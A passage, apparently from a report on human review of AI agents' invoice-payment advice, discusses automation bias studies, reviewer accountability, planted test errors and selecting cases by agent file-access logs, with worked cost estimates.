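Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea and two similar ones with 199 people, who chose a healthier ingredient for a meal with help from a simulated AI system. Some participants had to decide before they saw its suggestion. Others had to ask for it or wait for it. Taken together, these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation.

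The designs reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. They helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than others. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a firm that chose the screen its reviewers preferred might well end up with a less effective one.

The participants could judge the meal for themselves, but the accounts manager can do the same only if the firm gives her the source record. If she still sees only the €50 contract, without the amendment, she will reach the same wrong answer on her own, even though the measure removes the influence of the advice.

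Asking the reviewer to record her own judgement before she sees the agents' advice also takes time, because she has to work out each case without their help. The firm could do this only for a random sample of invoices or for the largest ones. With a random sample, the firm could also use these early judgements to learn what she knows that the agents don't.

### Making reviewers answer for accuracy

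Reviewers may check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told students in a simulated flight task that they would have to justify different aspects of their performance. Those who expected to justify their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer errors of omission and commission.

In the 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, telling professional pilots that they would be held accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because more careful pilots may also feel more responsible. But the results suggest that announcing accountability adds little for people who already take their duties seriously.

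What reviewers are held accountable for also matters. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared, which rewards speed. The accounts manager could protect herself by holding every invoice if she had to answer only for overpayments, and would be safest approving everything if she had to answer only for departing from the agents' advice. A fair measure would count both wrong payments and wrong holds, weighted by what each costs the firm. To count the wrong payments, the firm would have to audit some of the invoices she approved.

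Holding a reviewer accountable gives her a reason to look for missing information, but not the access or time to find it. If an amendment is in a mailbox she can't open, holding her responsible for missing it would be unfair and wouldn't help her catch it.

### Planted errors

To keep human reviewers alert to rare problems, airport security software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and then tells the screener whether they found it. This measures each screener's catch rate, gives them feedback they seldom get in ordinary work, and lets them see weapons more often.

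Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* that people miss more targets when targets are rare because they become less willing to say they have seen one. Their ability to tell a weapon from a harmless object did not get worse. Several attempts to change this failed, but short periods of practice helped when targets were common and people learned the result each time. People then remained more willing to report a target when targets became rare again.

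Greater willingness to report a target also means more false alarms. The firm should therefore measure wrong holds as well when it plants errors.

Suppose the agents report 90% of amendments, leaving ten gaps in 1,000 payments. The firm could add 40 test invoices, each with an amendment missing from the agents' note. About 5% of the items the manager reviews would then contain a gap, instead of 1%. At three minutes each, the tests would take her two hours, which costs €80, and someone would also have to prepare them and make sure that nobody pays them. If she caught half of them, the firm could estimate her catch rate to within about 15 percentage points, and more precisely after a few months of tests.

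The estimate holds only for gaps like the planted ones. Amendments are easy to plant because the firm already knows about them, but it can't plant a kind of gap that nobody has thought of. If every test amendment sat in the same folder, the reviewer would learn to check that folder. It is safer to copy real gaps found in audits and to vary where the evidence is. The firm should also tell staff that tests exist and use early results for training, since hidden tests that lead to punishment could damage trust.

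### Sending fewer cases to people

Most of these measures take more time per case than reviewers have. A firm can free up that time by sending reviewers fewer cases, as long as it still sends the ones that most need review.

As explained earlier, an agent's confidence is a poor guide to missing information. A log of the files it didn't open is more promising. In the running example, 50 of 1,000 payments have a hidden amendment, and the manager stops 18 of them by spending three minutes on every payment. Suppose the log shows unopened messages or attachments for 200 payments, including 45 of the 50 with a hidden amendment. If she reviewed only those 200 and spent nine minutes on each, including a mailbox search, she would work 30 hours instead of 50. At the earlier rates for finding the fact (80%) and acting correctly (90%), she would stop 32 overpayments instead of 18.

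The result depends on the figure of 45, which is invented. If suppliers attach something to nearly every email, the log will flag almost every payment. If agents open the attachments but misread them, it will flag the wrong payments.

A firm can also send reviewers the doubtful parts of a case. Bedi and colleagues compared flagging individual sentences with rejecting whole summaries that might contain invented content. At the same risk target, rejection discarded 28% to 84% of summaries, including many with no invented content, while flagging required a second look at 8% to 24% of sentences. The comparison covered only invented content, which a flag can mark because it appears in the summary. For omissions, the reviewer has to read parts of the source instead, and for long records that meant reading most of the source.

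Selection means that nobody reviews the other 800 payments, and in this example five of them still have a hidden amendment. The firm can check a random sample of them, but at that rate it would need about 480 checks for a 95% chance of finding even one gap. At 40 checks a month, that would take a year, and a change to the agents in the meantime could make the early results out of date.
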